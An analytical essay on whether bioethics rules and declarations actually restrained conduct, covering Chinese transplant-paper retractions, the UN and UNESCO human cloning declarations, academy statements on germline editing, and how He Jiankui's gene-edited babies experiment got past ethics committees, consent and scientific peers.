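Journals can refuse a paper for what its authors admit or leave out, but they seldom know what happened in the hospital. Transplant research in China shows how large the gap between what papers report and what hospitals do can be. Chinese hospitals have used prisoners as organ donors, and a prisoner facing execution cannot consent freely. International transplant standards require donors to consent without coercion, and journals are supposed to apply those standards to the research they publish.

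Rogers, Robertson and colleagues (2019) reviewed 445 papers on transplants in China. Only six (1%) reported that the donors had consented to donation, while 324 (73%) reported that an ethics committee had approved the research, most likely because journals routinely asked for a statement about committee approval and rarely asked about donors.

Neither number measures conduct. Some donors in the other 439 papers may have consented without the papers mentioning it, and a sentence about committee approval doesn't prove that a committee considered where the organs came from. Some assurances were very hard to believe. Nineteen papers that denied using prisoners' organs covered transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor program.

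*PLOS ONE*, an American journal, retracted at least five Chinese transplant papers in 2019 after asking their authors for evidence. One paper stated that every donor or family had given written consent and that no organ came from an executed prisoner, but its authors supplied no documents to support this (*Retraction*, 2019). For another paper, the authors sent an ethics approval dated after patient recruitment had begun (*Retraction*, 2019). The first author explained that the team had studied only the recipients and had nothing to do with obtaining the organs. The journal also asked for proof of ethics approval for its papers on cancers after transplants, bile duct damage and organ rejection, but received none.

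The editors could have asked for the same documents before they published. Journals mostly take an author's statement about ethics on trust, since they have no inspectors and receive far more papers than they could investigate. A required statement works well on researchers who are unwilling to lie, and may prompt some of them to get an approval they would otherwise have skipped. Researchers who are willing to lie can provide the statement without getting the approval. Registration is a better condition than most because an editor can look up the entry and its date without relying on the author's word.

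### People who do not need the paper

A retraction also comes too late to affect the operation. The surgeons transplanted the organs to treat patients, and would presumably have done so even if no journal would publish the results. An editor's refusal to publish changes behavior only if people do the work partly to publish it.

Much of the work that bioethics declarations try to prevent may not depend on publication. A private fertility clinic earns its money from patients, who may care more about a promised baby than about an article. A company may prefer to keep its results secret from competitors. If it also doesn't need a regulator's approval, neither journals nor regulators, the gatekeepers that worked best for clinical trials, have power over it. Someone who knows that an experiment is illegal has a reason not to write it up.

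Even a scientist eager to publish can misjudge what editors will accept, or hope that a sensational result will persuade them. Journals rejected He Jiankui's manuscript on the first gene-edited babies, but only after the babies had been born.

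## Government declarations against human cloning

A private fertility clinic may be able to operate without journals or grants, but it can't safely ignore criminal law. Governments that want to stop a practice everywhere sometimes start with a joint declaration asking each country to pass its own law.

A declaration can easily make no difference, because a government can vote for it and then pass no law, or pass a law it had already drafted. Human cloning is a useful test because the UN's 2005 declaration covered both cloning to make a child, which nobody is known to have achieved, and cloning to obtain stem cells, which several laboratories have done.

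### From Dolly to the UN

Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in Scotland in July 1996. Her creators announced her birth in February 1997, and governments adopted UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* that November. Article 11 provides that practices contrary to human dignity, "such as reproductive cloning of human beings, shall not be permitted". It does not specify who should refuse permission, and only invites states and international organizations to take the necessary measures. The declaration does not mention research cloning.

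Binding rules covered only part of the world. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) reports that only 23 of the Council of Europe's 47 members had ratified its protocol against cloning people, and that the European Union's charter of rights applies only to EU law. In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly for a worldwide treaty.

Governments agreed that nobody should clone a child but disagreed on whether a treaty should also ban research cloning. A group including Costa Rica and the United States feared that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would imply approval of research cloning, which creates and destroys embryos. UN News' *General Assembly asked to consider draft resolution on human cloning* reports that 57 countries sponsored a call for a treaty against all human cloning. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and others wanted to keep research cloning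 legal and would not sign such a treaty.

In November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed postponing the debate for two years. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* (2002), a chronology of the talks, records that the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The General Assembly resumed the debate after one year, but the split remained, and in November 2004 the negotiators gave up on a treaty and agreed to write a declaration.

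All the negotiating governments wanted to ban reproductive cloning. A treaty limited to that ban failed because each side preferred no treaty to a compromise on cloning for research.

### A declaration with two readings

The United Nations (2005) asked governments to outlaw all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. If "inasmuch as" means "because", the request covers all human cloning. If it means "to the extent that", the request covers only the forms that offend dignity, and each government can decide which those are.

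Governments read the UN declaration on human cloning differently. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) summarizes the delegates' speeches. The American representative welcomed the text as a call to ban every form of human cloning. Russia also voted for it, but hoped that states would leave room for research cloning. China, whose policy was much the same as Russia's, voted against it because it thought the vague wording could amount to a ban on such research.

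The General Assembly adopted the declaration on March 8, 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Seven more countries later told the UN that they had meant to vote in favor. Their votes would have raised the total to 91 of the 191 members, still less than half.

Several governments announced that they would carry on as before. Britain would continue to permit research cloning, Belgium and Sweden did not feel bound, and Japan expected no effect on its policy. The Progress Educational Trust lists Singapore and South Korea among the other countries that expected no change to their research. Its *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* quotes Britain's ambassador, who complained that the ambiguous text might "sow confusion" about the research.

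A country's vote was also a poor guide to its laws. Norway and Canada prohibited both kinds of cloning but voted against the declaration. Norway's delegate said he saw no merit in a nonbinding text. The United States voted for it, although Congress had banned neither kind. The House of Representatives had twice passed a total ban, but the bills stalled in the Senate over the question that divided the UN.

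### UNESCO tries again

UNESCO, which has one bioethics committee of independent experts and another of government representatives, returned to the idea of a treaty in 2008. According to Langlois, who attended several of the committees' meetings, a working group of the experts recommended a treaty that year, settled for more discussion in 2009, and recommended a treaty or a moratorium in 2010.

Most of the government representatives thought that a treaty would revive the quarrel of 2001 to 2005. Germany, which had helped to start the UN talks, now called a treaty premature, and one of the experts asked why it had seemed timely nine years earlier. In 2011 the experts split, and some wanted to vote on the working group's statement. The chair refused because the committee had always worked by consensus, which in effect gave every member a veto.

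The chair thought agreement would always be impossible because the dispute was really about the moral status of the embryo. Langlois puts more of the blame on the procedure. The public session on cloning at one 2011 meeting lasted little more than an hour, and she thinks longer discussions with more outside participants might have got further. Events in 2015 give her explanation some support. The experts again asked for a binding ban on reproductive cloning, and the government representatives called the recommendations timely after changes that gave both committees more time. But UNESCO did not start drafting a treaty, and the experts' program for 2016 and 2017 did not mention cloning.

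### Research cloning continued

When South Korea's delegate defended research cloning at the UN in February 2005, his country had the world's most celebrated program. Hwang Woo-suk, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, had reported in 2004 that his team obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. In May 2005, two months after the UN vote, he reported eleven more sets of stem cells, matched to individual patients. An article in the Center for Genetics and Society's *U.N. Divided* describes his "rock-star status" in Korea.

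Hwang Woo-suk had faked his results. His university concluded in January 2006 that he had no stem cells from cloned embryos. Investigations also found that his team had collected more than 2,000 human eggs from about 120 women over three years, although his 2004 paper described 242 eggs from unpaid volunteers. Some of the women were paid. Two were junior researchers in his own laboratory, which he denied for more than a year. A junior researcher may find it hard to refuse her boss, and under the Declaration of Helsinki, doctors should be especially careful when seeking consent from people who depend on them.

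The UN declaration asked governments to prevent the exploitation of women in the life sciences, but there is no sign that this affected Hwang. Korean television journalists and anonymous scientists on the internet exposed him. In 2009 a Korean court gave him a suspended sentence for embezzlement and for buying eggs, which became a crime under national law at the start of 2005.

Other laboratories cloned human embryos without fraud. In 2005 a team in Newcastle, England, announced that it had cloned one under a British license. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon obtained the first genuine stem cells from cloned human embryos, using cells from a fetus and a baby. In 2014 two other groups did the same with cells from adults, including a woman with diabetes.

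The Oregon and diabetes experiments took place in the United States, which had pressed the UN for a total ban and voted for the declaration. The federal funding ban did not make the experiments illegal, and other funders paid for them.

Research cloning never became common, but the declaration probably contributed little to that. In 2007 Japanese and American scientists turned ordinary human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or embryos. After that, most laboratories that wanted cells matched to a patient had an easier way to get them.

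### The people who said they had cloned a child

Three groups announced attempts to clone a child after the UNESCO declaration of 1997. The best known was Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created human life. Clonaid announced in December 2002 that a cloned girl called Eve had been born. It promised a DNA test, which could easily have proved the claim, but never produced one.

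Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, claimed in 2002 that a patient was pregnant with a clone, but offered no proof. His former partner Panayiotis Zavos, who worked in the United States, said in 2009 that he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women and that none of the women had a lasting pregnancy.

Nobody has verified any of these claims, and the Clonaid and Antinori announcements may have been publicity stunts. If Zavos was truthful, though, some people ignored the declarations, and the lack of cloned children may just mean that they failed.

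### Why there are no cloned children

Governments all opposed cloning a child but were split over cloning for research, which is the most obvious difference between the two activities. But their agreement on cloning a child could have produced both the declarations and the laboratories' restraint, without the declarations having any effect. Most scientists able to attempt reproductive cloning already thought it was wrong.

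Cloning a child is also much harder than cloning an embryo for its stem cells. A research team needs an embryo that survives for five or six days, while reproductive cloning needs a pregnancy that lasts for months and ends in a healthy baby. Experiments on animals give some idea of the odds:

| Animals | Cells copied | Surrogate mothers | Young that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, the Dolly experiment (1996) | Adult | 13 | 1 |
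| Crab-eating macaques, Shanghai (2018) | Fetal | 21 | 2 |
| Crab-eating macaques, Shanghai (2018) | Adult | 42 | 0 |
| Rhesus monkey, Shanghai (2024) | Fetal | 7 | 1 |

The third row is probably the best guide to copying a living adult. The Shanghai team transferred 181 embryos made from adult monkey cells, and the only two infants born died soon afterwards. The team did better with fetal cells, but those can only make a copy of a fetus. For the 2024 result, the scientists also had to replace the part of the cloned embryo that forms the placenta with cells from an ordinary embryo.

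If a clinic matched the better result of 2018, two living infants from 21 surrogates, it would still have about a 67% chance of producing no baby with four women, the number Zavos mentioned. For a 90% chance of at least one baby, it would need about 23 women. It would also need hundreds of donated eggs and would have to keep all of this secret.

The 2018 figures also overstate how well clinics could have done in 2002, when no one had yet cloned a monkey from fetal or adult cells. So even if the declarations did nothing, we should expect about zero cloned children in the first two decades after Dolly.

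The low success rate is closely tied to the danger because most failures in cloned animals are miscarriages, deaths around birth or serious defects. In human cloning, a doctor would be exposing a woman and her child to the same harms. Ian Wilmut, who led the team that made Dolly, and the biologist Rudolf Jaenisch used this evidence in 2001 to argue against cloning people. Langlois finds that people on both sides of the ethical debate mostly agree that trying to clone a person would be wrong on safety grounds alone. In research cloning, the physical risk falls on the women who provide eggs. That risk is real, but ethics committees already accept it in fertility treatment.

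Demand for reproductive cloning was also weak. It had a few willing customers, mainly infertile couples and bereaved parents, but most infertile people could use IVF or donated eggs or sperm. Cloning would be a reasonable choice mainly for someone who wanted a genetic link to a child and had no usable eggs or sperm. Research cloning, by contrast, offered university scientists prestigious papers and possible treatments for common diseases.

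In September 2025 Mitalipov's team reported that it had put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs, made the eggs shed about half of those chromosomes, and fertilized the eggs with sperm. A child from such an egg would have two genetic parents and so would not be a clone. The method is far from ready, since only about 9% of the 82 eggs developed for six days and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. If it works, people without eggs will have less reason to want cloning, but more laboratories will have practiced the central step of cloning, which is moving a nucleus into an egg.

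### Whether the declarations produced the laws

Dozens of countries now forbid reproductive cloning, and many of them allow research cloning or don't regulate it. These laws, rather than the declarations, could well explain why there have been no cloned children since 2013, when the Oregon work made the first steps look more feasible. But the declarations could also have had an effect by prompting these laws, so it matters why parliaments passed them.

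In the cases where the reason is fairly clear, it was usually something else:

- Germany prohibited human cloning in 1990, before Dolly was born.
- Britain passed its ban in December 2001, within three weeks of a court ruling that its existing embryo law did not cover clones.
- Sweden told the UN in February 2005 that it was already planning a law against reproductive cloning.
- Brazil's ban became law 16 days after the UN vote. But Congress had been debating the bill beforehand, and Brazil voted against the declaration.
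- China made it a crime to implant a cloned embryo in 2021, as part of its response to the birth of gene-edited babies.

These examples don't rule out an effect in other countries. A government with few specialists might well borrow its policy from UNESCO, and a declaration could help such governments most. In *Negotiating Bioethics*, Langlois studied how UNESCO's declarations were negotiated and put into practice, interviewing policymakers, scientists and ethicists in Kenya, South Africa, France and Britain. In an earlier paper on Kenya and South Africa, she concluded that UNESCO's universal principles needed adapting to local conditions before they could mean much in practice. Her work covers UNESCO's general bioethics principles as well as cloning, so it is only indirect evidence about article 11.

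UNESCO's own working group found in 2011 that some developing countries still had no rules on reproductive cloning and that the nonbinding texts were not enough to protect them. By then, almost 14 years had passed since UNESCO asked governments to act in its declaration, and six since the UN asked them in its own to legislate "without delay".

The clearest effect of the UNESCO declaration was on the UN declaration, which quotes its article 11. Belgium proposed the quotation, but the committee accepted it by only 59 votes to 47.

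Comparing the two kinds of cloning may be unfair to the declarations, because the texts were never equally clear about them. UNESCO condemned reproductive cloning by name with broad support, while the UN condemned research cloning, if it condemned it at all, in an ambiguous sentence that a minority of its members voted for. The comparison may therefore show only that a divided declaration fails, and a united one might still work. But the united declaration also had the easier task, since it opposed something difficult, dangerous and unpopular.

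The defender's case would be stronger if a country with no plans for a ban before 1997 or 2005 then passed one that cited the declaration, or if its ministers gave the declaration as their reason in parliamentary debates. Internal letters showing that a clinic in a country with no statute dropped a serious cloning project because of article 11 would also help. Without such evidence, the declarations look more like a record of what governments already believed than a cause of the restraint.

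The laws may also become outdated. Langlois notes that most of them define cloning as the transfer of a body cell's nucleus into an egg, so they might not cover a child made by a newer method. She suggests that governments share model laws and practical experience, which could help countries without rules even if UNESCO never agrees on a treaty.

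## Academy statements on germline editing, 2015 to 2018

The UN wrote its cloning declaration for governments. When CRISPR made it realistic to edit the genes of human embryos, academies of science and professional societies wrote most of the statements on the practice, and they addressed many of them directly to scientists. Laboratories were editing embryos during the same years, so we can compare the statements' recommendations with what scientists did.

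### Huang's embryos

In 2014, about a year before the first of these statements, Junjiu Huang of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou began using CRISPR on human embryos to see whether it could repair the mutated gene that causes beta-thalassemia, an inherited blood disease. About a tenth of people in Guangzhou carry a mutation for the disease, according to MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018).

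Liang, Xu and colleagues (2015) used embryos from eggs that two sperm had fertilized. In *CRISPR/Cas9-mediated gene editing in human tripronuclear zygotes*, they explain that "ethical concerns preclude studies of gene editing in normal embryos". These abnormal embryos make up about 2% to 5% of those in IVF treatment. They can grow in a dish for a while but never develop normally in a womb, so clinics discard them.

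Huang's team injected 86 embryos, of which 71 survived. CRISPR cut the target gene in 28 of the 54 they tested, but only four of those 28 contained the repair the team had supplied. The edited embryos were also mosaics, meaning that different cells carried different changes, so a doctor could not tell from one or two cells what the rest contained. CRISPR also cut some of the wrong genes. Huang said in Scientific American's *Chinese Scientists Genetically Modify Human Embryos* that he stopped because the method would have to work almost every time before anyone used it on normal embryos.

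His choice of embryos looks like real restraint. Editing embryos for research was legal in China, he gave his reason in the paper, and the choice left him open to the criticism that the abnormal embryos might explain his poor results. But he cited general ethical concerns rather than a particular text, and discarded embryos were also easy to get.

The norm against germline editing was widespread before 2015. Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists* reports that in 2014 the bioethicist Tetsuya Ishii found laws or guidelines against the practice in 29 of 39 countries. Under a 2003 Chinese guideline, IVF clinics were not to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo.

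*Nature* and *Science* both rejected Huang's paper. He said ethical objections were part of the reason, and neither journal would comment. Reviewers also called the work sloppy, so it isn't clear how much the ethics mattered. The rejections delayed him by a few months at most. *Protein & Cell*, a journal in Beijing, published the paper in April 2015 with an editorial. The editorial, *Urgency to rein in the gene-editing technology* (Zhang, 2015), denied endorsing such work and asked scientists to avoid ethically risky studies until there were new rules. By September 2017 the same journal had published at least two more studies of edited human embryos.

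Huang chose his embryos before any of the 2015 statements existed, so the statements can't have influenced that choice. Instead, his unpublished paper helped prompt the first appeal.

### Two appeals in one week

On March 12, 2015, *Nature* published a call to stop all editing of human embryos, eggs and sperm, even for research. Lanphier, Urnov and three colleagues wrote it, and some of the biotech executives behind it had seen Huang's results. The five thought that editing embryos was dangerous and that others could exploit the research for non-medical purposes. They also worried that a public outcry would damage somatic cell editing, which all of them worked on or promoted. Lanphier ran a company developing such treatments.

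A week later *Science* published a different request, *A Prudent Path Forward* (Baltimore, Berg and colleagues, 2015). It asked scientists to "strongly discourage" any attempt to make a gene-edited baby while public discussion went on, but to encourage laboratory research on the technique. Its 18 authors included Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, and at least five had ties to biotech companies. David Baltimore and Paul Berg both signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA.

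The scientists who made these appeals gave up less than Boyer and Cohen, who had given up a lead over their rivals under the 1974 letter. Lanphier's group asked other people to stop research that its own members were not doing, and there is no sign that anyone who signed the *Science* appeal had been planning to create a gene-edited baby.

Scientists mostly agreed with the second appeal but split over the first. In Scientific American's *Human Embryo Editing Sparks Epic Ethical Debate*, the bioethicist John Harris says that Huang's work was no worse than IVF clinics' routine disposal of embryos that cannot develop. In *Towards a Global Germline Ethics?*, Chan makes a related objection to the *Nature* appeal, that an edited embryo can affect future generations only if someone uses it to start a pregnancy.

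### Embryo research went on

The call in *Nature* to stop research had little visible effect. In April 2015 a Chinese source told reporters that at least four groups in China were working on editing human embryos. Xingxu Huang of ShanghaiTech University was seeking his ethics committee's permission to edit discarded embryos when the call came out. Two years later he and colleagues published such a study, *Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos* (Li, Liu et al., 2017).

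By October 2018 MIT Technology Review could find ten papers on edited human embryos, eight from China and one each from the United States and Britain. These are the main ones:

| Published | Country | Embryos |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | China | Unable to develop |
| 2016 | China | Unable to develop |
| March 2017 | China | Some normally fertilized |
| August 2017 | United States | Normally fertilized, made for the study |
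| August 2017 | China | Unable to develop |
| September 2017 | China | Unable to develop |
| September 2017 | Britain | Normally fertilized, left over from IVF |

The September 2017 Chinese study is Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2017), *Highly efficient base editing in human tripronuclear zygotes*. The American study came from Shoukhrat Mitalipov's laboratory in Oregon, which had earlier obtained stem cells from cloned embryos. His team fertilized healthy donated eggs with sperm from a man who carried a mutation for heart disease.

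In 2014 Huang treated normal embryos as off limits, but within about three years teams in three countries were editing them. The academies' statements mostly supported such research, so the teams were not defying them.

None of these teams is known to have tried to start a pregnancy. This is weak evidence that the statements worked, because the method was still unreliable and other rules also restricted such attempts. Starting such a pregnancy was illegal in Britain and violated China's 2003 guideline, and US budget law barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering a trial.

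### How the wording changed

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held the first international summit on human gene editing, in Washington. Its 12-member organizing committee, which Baltimore chaired, concluded in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that research on embryos should proceed, but that "the modified cells should not be used to establish a pregnancy". The committee called clinical use "irresponsible" unless and until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. It added that this position "should be revisited on a regular basis".

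Fourteen months later, a committee of 22 experts examined the question in much more detail in the National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017). It found that heritable editing was not ready to try in people, but that "caution does not mean prohibition", in the words of the accompanying press release. Trials could be acceptable under strict oversight if they met ten criteria, which Brokowski (2018) lists in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* Among other things, there must be no reasonable alternative, the aim must be to prevent a serious disease, and researchers must change the gene only to a version common in healthy people. They must also have credible safety data and a plan to follow up the children.

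The committee admitted that terms such as "reasonable alternatives" and "serious disease or condition" were necessarily vague, and expected societies to interpret them differently. Two doctors could honestly disagree about whether testing embryos and choosing a healthy one is a reasonable alternative to editing, which makes this condition harder to check than whether an embryo is more than 14 days old.

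The Nuffield Council on Bioethics went further in July 2018, concluding that using heritable editing "to influence the characteristics of future generations could be ethically acceptable in some circumstances" (quoted in Rosemann, Balen and colleagues, 2019, *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*). That wording does not limit the use to serious disease.

The second summit met in Hong Kong in November 2018, just after news broke of the first gene-edited babies. Its organizers condemned that experiment but wrote in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) that it was time to define a "pathway" toward trials.

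| Date | Issuer | Position on clinical use | What would have to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | First summit's organizers | "Irresponsible" for now | Safety resolved, "broad societal consensus", oversight |
| February 2017 | US National Academies | Not ready, but trials might be permissible | Ten criteria and strict oversight |
| July 2018 | Nuffield Council | Could be acceptable in some circumstances | Certain preconditions, with wide public participation |
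| November 2018 | Second summit's organizers | "Irresponsible at this time" | Risks addressed, compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, oversight, follow-up |

None of these bodies thought that anyone should go ahead yet. The German Ethics Council, which Brokowski cites, noticed a subtle change in opinion after 2015. The older view was that nobody should attempt heritable editing while its risks were unknown, which left open whether knowing the risks would be enough to justify it. The newer view was that heritable editing is acceptable once scientists have measured those risks accurately.

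The requirement for societal consensus also weakened. None of the ten criteria in the 2017 report requires consensus, and Brokowski does not count the report among the texts that call for it. The report calls for public participation, a weaker condition, since a government can consult the public and then go ahead despite strong opposition. Rosemann and colleagues nevertheless report complaints that the November 2018 summit played down a commitment to consensus that the 2017 and Nuffield reports had kept. The summit's organizers simply expected public acceptance to vary from country to country.

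These texts were not independent of one another. Five people, including Baltimore and Doudna, served on the organizing committees of both summits. Alta Charo, who co-chaired the 2017 report, had signed the *Science* appeal and later helped organize the second summit.

### Sixty-one statements

Brokowski reviewed 61 statements issued from the beginning of 2015 to early 2018. They came from scientific and medical societies, national academies, ethics councils, companies such as Merck and Editas Medicine, and the White House, mostly in Europe and the United States. Her table has no separate entry for China, which produced most of the embryo research, although the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted the 2015 summit.

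In one researcher's review, 54% of the statements called heritable editing impermissible for now, and another 11% agreed but were expressly open to allowing it under certain conditions. Another 30% had an unclear position or none, and 5% were open to exploring heritable editing further. A Dutch report in that last group suggested that doctors might have a moral duty to offer it if it proved safe and effective.

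Grouping the entries in her table by year shows how opinion moved:

| Year | Statements | Called for a moratorium | Called heritable editing impermissible for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 20 | 7 | 16 (80%) |
| 2016 | 16 | 2 | 10 (63%) |
| 2017 and early 2018 | 25 | 0 | 14 (56%) |

Different organizations issued statements in different years, so some of this change may reflect who was writing. Still, new statements had stopped calling for a moratorium more than a year before the first gene-edited babies were born.

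Safety drew the most agreement, with 57 of the 61 statements raising it as a concern. Forty-eight encouraged public input, but only five encouraged societal consensus. Together, the statements showed that most of the field opposed using germline editing to make a baby at that point, but not who would stop a scientist who tried. Conley and colleagues note that few of the statements gave specific rules for oversight, and Brokowski asks who would be accountable under the 2017 criteria if something went wrong.

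### Updating or opening the door

The academies' defenders can say that the academies kept their 2015 promise to revisit the question as the science advanced. By 2018 the second summit's organizers reported much better precision and far fewer unintended cuts, and doctors were testing somatic editing in patients. The 2017 committee also had a moral reason not to rule out germline editing, because it might give some parents who carry a genetic disease their best chance of having a healthy child related to both of them.

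The American committee's move away from the 2015 wording in its February 2017 report seems to owe more to ethical argument than to data from embryos. At the time, the only published experiments on edited human embryos were two Chinese ones on embryos that could not develop, and neither had worked well. The committee could, however, draw on newer results from animals and cells.

Critics saw the report as a move toward allowing heritable editing. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report* calls it a radical break with existing policy and public opinion. The center, which campaigns against heritable editing, quotes the report as recommending that trials "should be permitted". The recommendation allowed them only within a strict regulatory framework, but an ambitious scientist could also leave out that condition. He Jiankui, who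 made the first gene-edited babies, told others that the Americans had "approved" the idea. Supporters also noticed the change. BioNews' *Major US report supports human genome editing* describes the report as more permissive than the 2015 summit and says that researchers broadly welcomed it.

There is some evidence that the criteria influenced laboratories that had no plans for a baby. Fan Yong, a scientist in Guangzhou, told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that his team was mainly selecting diseases that only embryo editing could cure. One candidate was deafness in couples where both partners have the same genetic cause, because none of their embryos would be free of it. This fits the American requirement that there be no reasonable alternative. However, the reporter rather than Fan made that connection, and a sensible doctor might have chosen the same cases without any report.

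Both readings can be true, because the academies could have changed their minds honestly and still encouraged someone to go ahead. Under the 2015 wording, a scientist who wanted to make a gene-edited baby would have had to argue that society had agreed to it, which nobody could plausibly claim. The 2017 criteria allowed him to argue instead that his chosen disease was serious and the alternatives unreasonable, and the committee had already conceded that people would interpret those words differently.

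## How the 2018 gene-edited babies experiment went ahead

In March 2017, a month after the American academies published their criteria for heritable editing, He Jiankui applied to a hospital for permission to make gene-edited babies. He was a biophysicist in his early thirties at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and had no license to practice medicine. Twin girls were born in October 2018, and a Chinese court later confirmed the birth of a third child.

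In principle, He Jiankui had to get past other scientists, an ethics committee, the parents, a trial registry, journal editors and Chinese rules. What happened at each step can be traced because he kept telling people about his progress and reporters later obtained many of the emails.

He Jiankui's field was DNA sequencing, not gene editing. He earned his doctorate at Rice University in Texas under Michael Deem, then worked at Stanford for Stephen Quake, an inventor of sequencing methods. In 2012 he returned to China and founded Direct Genomics to sell a machine based on one of Quake's inventions.

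The experiment used CRISPR to disable the CCR5 gene, which makes a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. In each couple, the husband had HIV and the wife did not. The team washed the husband's sperm before fertilization, which removes the virus, so he could not infect the child even without the edit. The edit could only protect the child from catching HIV later in life. He Jiankui said he wanted to spare the children the stigma that their fathers had suffered.

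### What he told other scientists

In January 2017, He Jiankui spoke at a small meeting in Berkeley, California, that the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna and the Stanford bioethicist William Hurlbut had organized. In *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, the reporter Jon Cohen writes that He described experiments on mice, monkeys and human embryos that could not develop, and ended by warning that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later, He applied for ethics approval.

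Chinese investigators later found that He Jiankui had been assembling a team since June 2016. Quake recalls hearing in August 2016 that He Jiankui, his former researcher, wanted to be the first to make gene-edited babies. In July 2017, with the trial under way, He Jiankui told a conference in New York that the field should go slowly because a single failure might kill it, but he did not mention the trial.

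The scientific consensus affected what He Jiankui said in public, but there is no sign that it delayed him. His caution also made him easy to overlook. Doudna told Cohen that she had no idea what he was planning, partly because he had published so little on gene editing.

### The hospital's approval

The application, dated March 7, 2017, went to the Shenzhen HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital. It promised babies resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera, and predicted that the work would be the greatest medical achievement since IVF. Seven members of the ethics committee appeared to have signed it. The committee's chair, Lin Zhitong, was an administrator at the hospital and a former director of Direct Genomics.

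After the news broke, the hospital said that the committee had never met to discuss the project and that someone had probably forged the signatures. Investigators in Guangdong province also concluded in January 2019 that the ethics papers were forged. Cohen points out that the investigators released no proof, and the hospital had an obvious reason to deny involvement. Even a genuine approval would hardly be reassuring, because the chair had a connection to the applicant's company.

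The team also had approval from only one of the two hospitals where it worked. Quake learned this when he met He Jiankui after the births. He Jiankui soon wrote to him that the second hospital had now signed to acknowledge the first hospital's approval letter, but by then it was too late for any committee to protect the twins.

### What the couples agreed to

On June 10, 2017, two couples came to a conference room at the university. He Jiankui and a junior colleague took them through the consent forms in a meeting of about 50 minutes, while Deem and Yu Jun, a prominent Chinese genome scientist, sat across the table. Both couples agreed to take part, and six more joined later.

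The forms described the project as AIDS vaccine research, according to *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021). One form said that the technique might produce "an IVF baby naturally immunized against AIDS". The forms mentioned that CRISPR might cut the wrong part of the DNA, but did not explain what that could do to a child. He Jiankui also seems not to have told the couples that sperm washing would already prevent the father from infecting the baby.

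According to the Associated Press' *Chinese researcher claims first gene-edited babies*, the couples could ask for unedited embryos. The team edited 16 of 22 embryos and used 11 of them in six implantation attempts before the twin pregnancy.

But the couples would have found it hard to walk away. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* values the IVF treatment, care and daily allowances at about $40,000. Chinese rules also barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, and the investigators found that the team had got around this by having other people take the husbands' blood tests. For couples having trouble conceiving, the trial may have been the only way to get IVF in China. The scientist in charge also asked for their consent himself, which research ethics discourages because people find it hard to refuse the person running the study.

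### The sixty people who knew or suspected

Ryan Ferrell, who handled publicity for He Jiankui, counted about 60 people outside the study who knew about or suspected the experiment before the news broke. They included a Nobel laureate, people who helped write the academies' 2017 report, business executives and at least one Chinese politician. Ferrell is not a neutral source, because he later did some work for He Jiankui's wife, and it is hard to know how strongly some of the 60 suspected the experiment. But reporters have confirmed enough names to show that the plan was not a secret among He Jiankui's contacts.

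Quake was probably the first to know of He Jiankui's plan. In The New York Times' *Gene-Edited Babies*, he recalls telling He Jiankui in 2016 that it was a terrible idea. When that had no effect, he advised him to get ethics approval and informed consent, and to address a serious medical need. Quake assumed that He Jiankui would stop if an ethics committee rejected the plan. In June 2017 Quake received a document stating that a committee had approved it, and decided that the trial was the hospital's responsibility.

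When He Jiankui announced the pregnancy in April 2018, Quake replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Quake did not tell He Jiankui to stop in any of the emails he showed the newspaper, most of which were from 2017 and 2018. The president of the Shenzhen university accused Quake of helping with the experiment. Quake denied this. Stanford cleared Quake, Hurlbut and a third scientist, Matthew Porteus, but did not publish its findings.

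Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, was a scientific adviser to Direct Genomics. When he heard of the pregnancy, he replied that the edit met no real medical need and put the child's health at risk, and that he would rather not hear any more about it. In *US Nobelist was told of gene-edited babies, emails show*, Choi and Marchione (2019) found that Mello remained an adviser for eight more months.

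William Hurlbut spent many hours discussing ethics with He Jiankui, hoping to slow him down. Hurlbut says he would have organized a meeting with He Jiankui and others if he had realized the experiment was happening. He began to suspect around the end of October 2018, according to the Associated Press' *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018), that He Jiankui had placed an edited embryo in a woman's womb, but the twins had already been born by then.

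Deem was much closer to the work. He owned a small stake in two of He Jiankui's companies, attended the consent meeting and defended the experiment when it became public. His lawyers later said he had not met the parents of the edited children. Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* cites reports that Deem was the last author listed on the manuscript about the trial and regularly received data on the participants, which he denies. Rice University investigated him, and he left in the summer of 2020.

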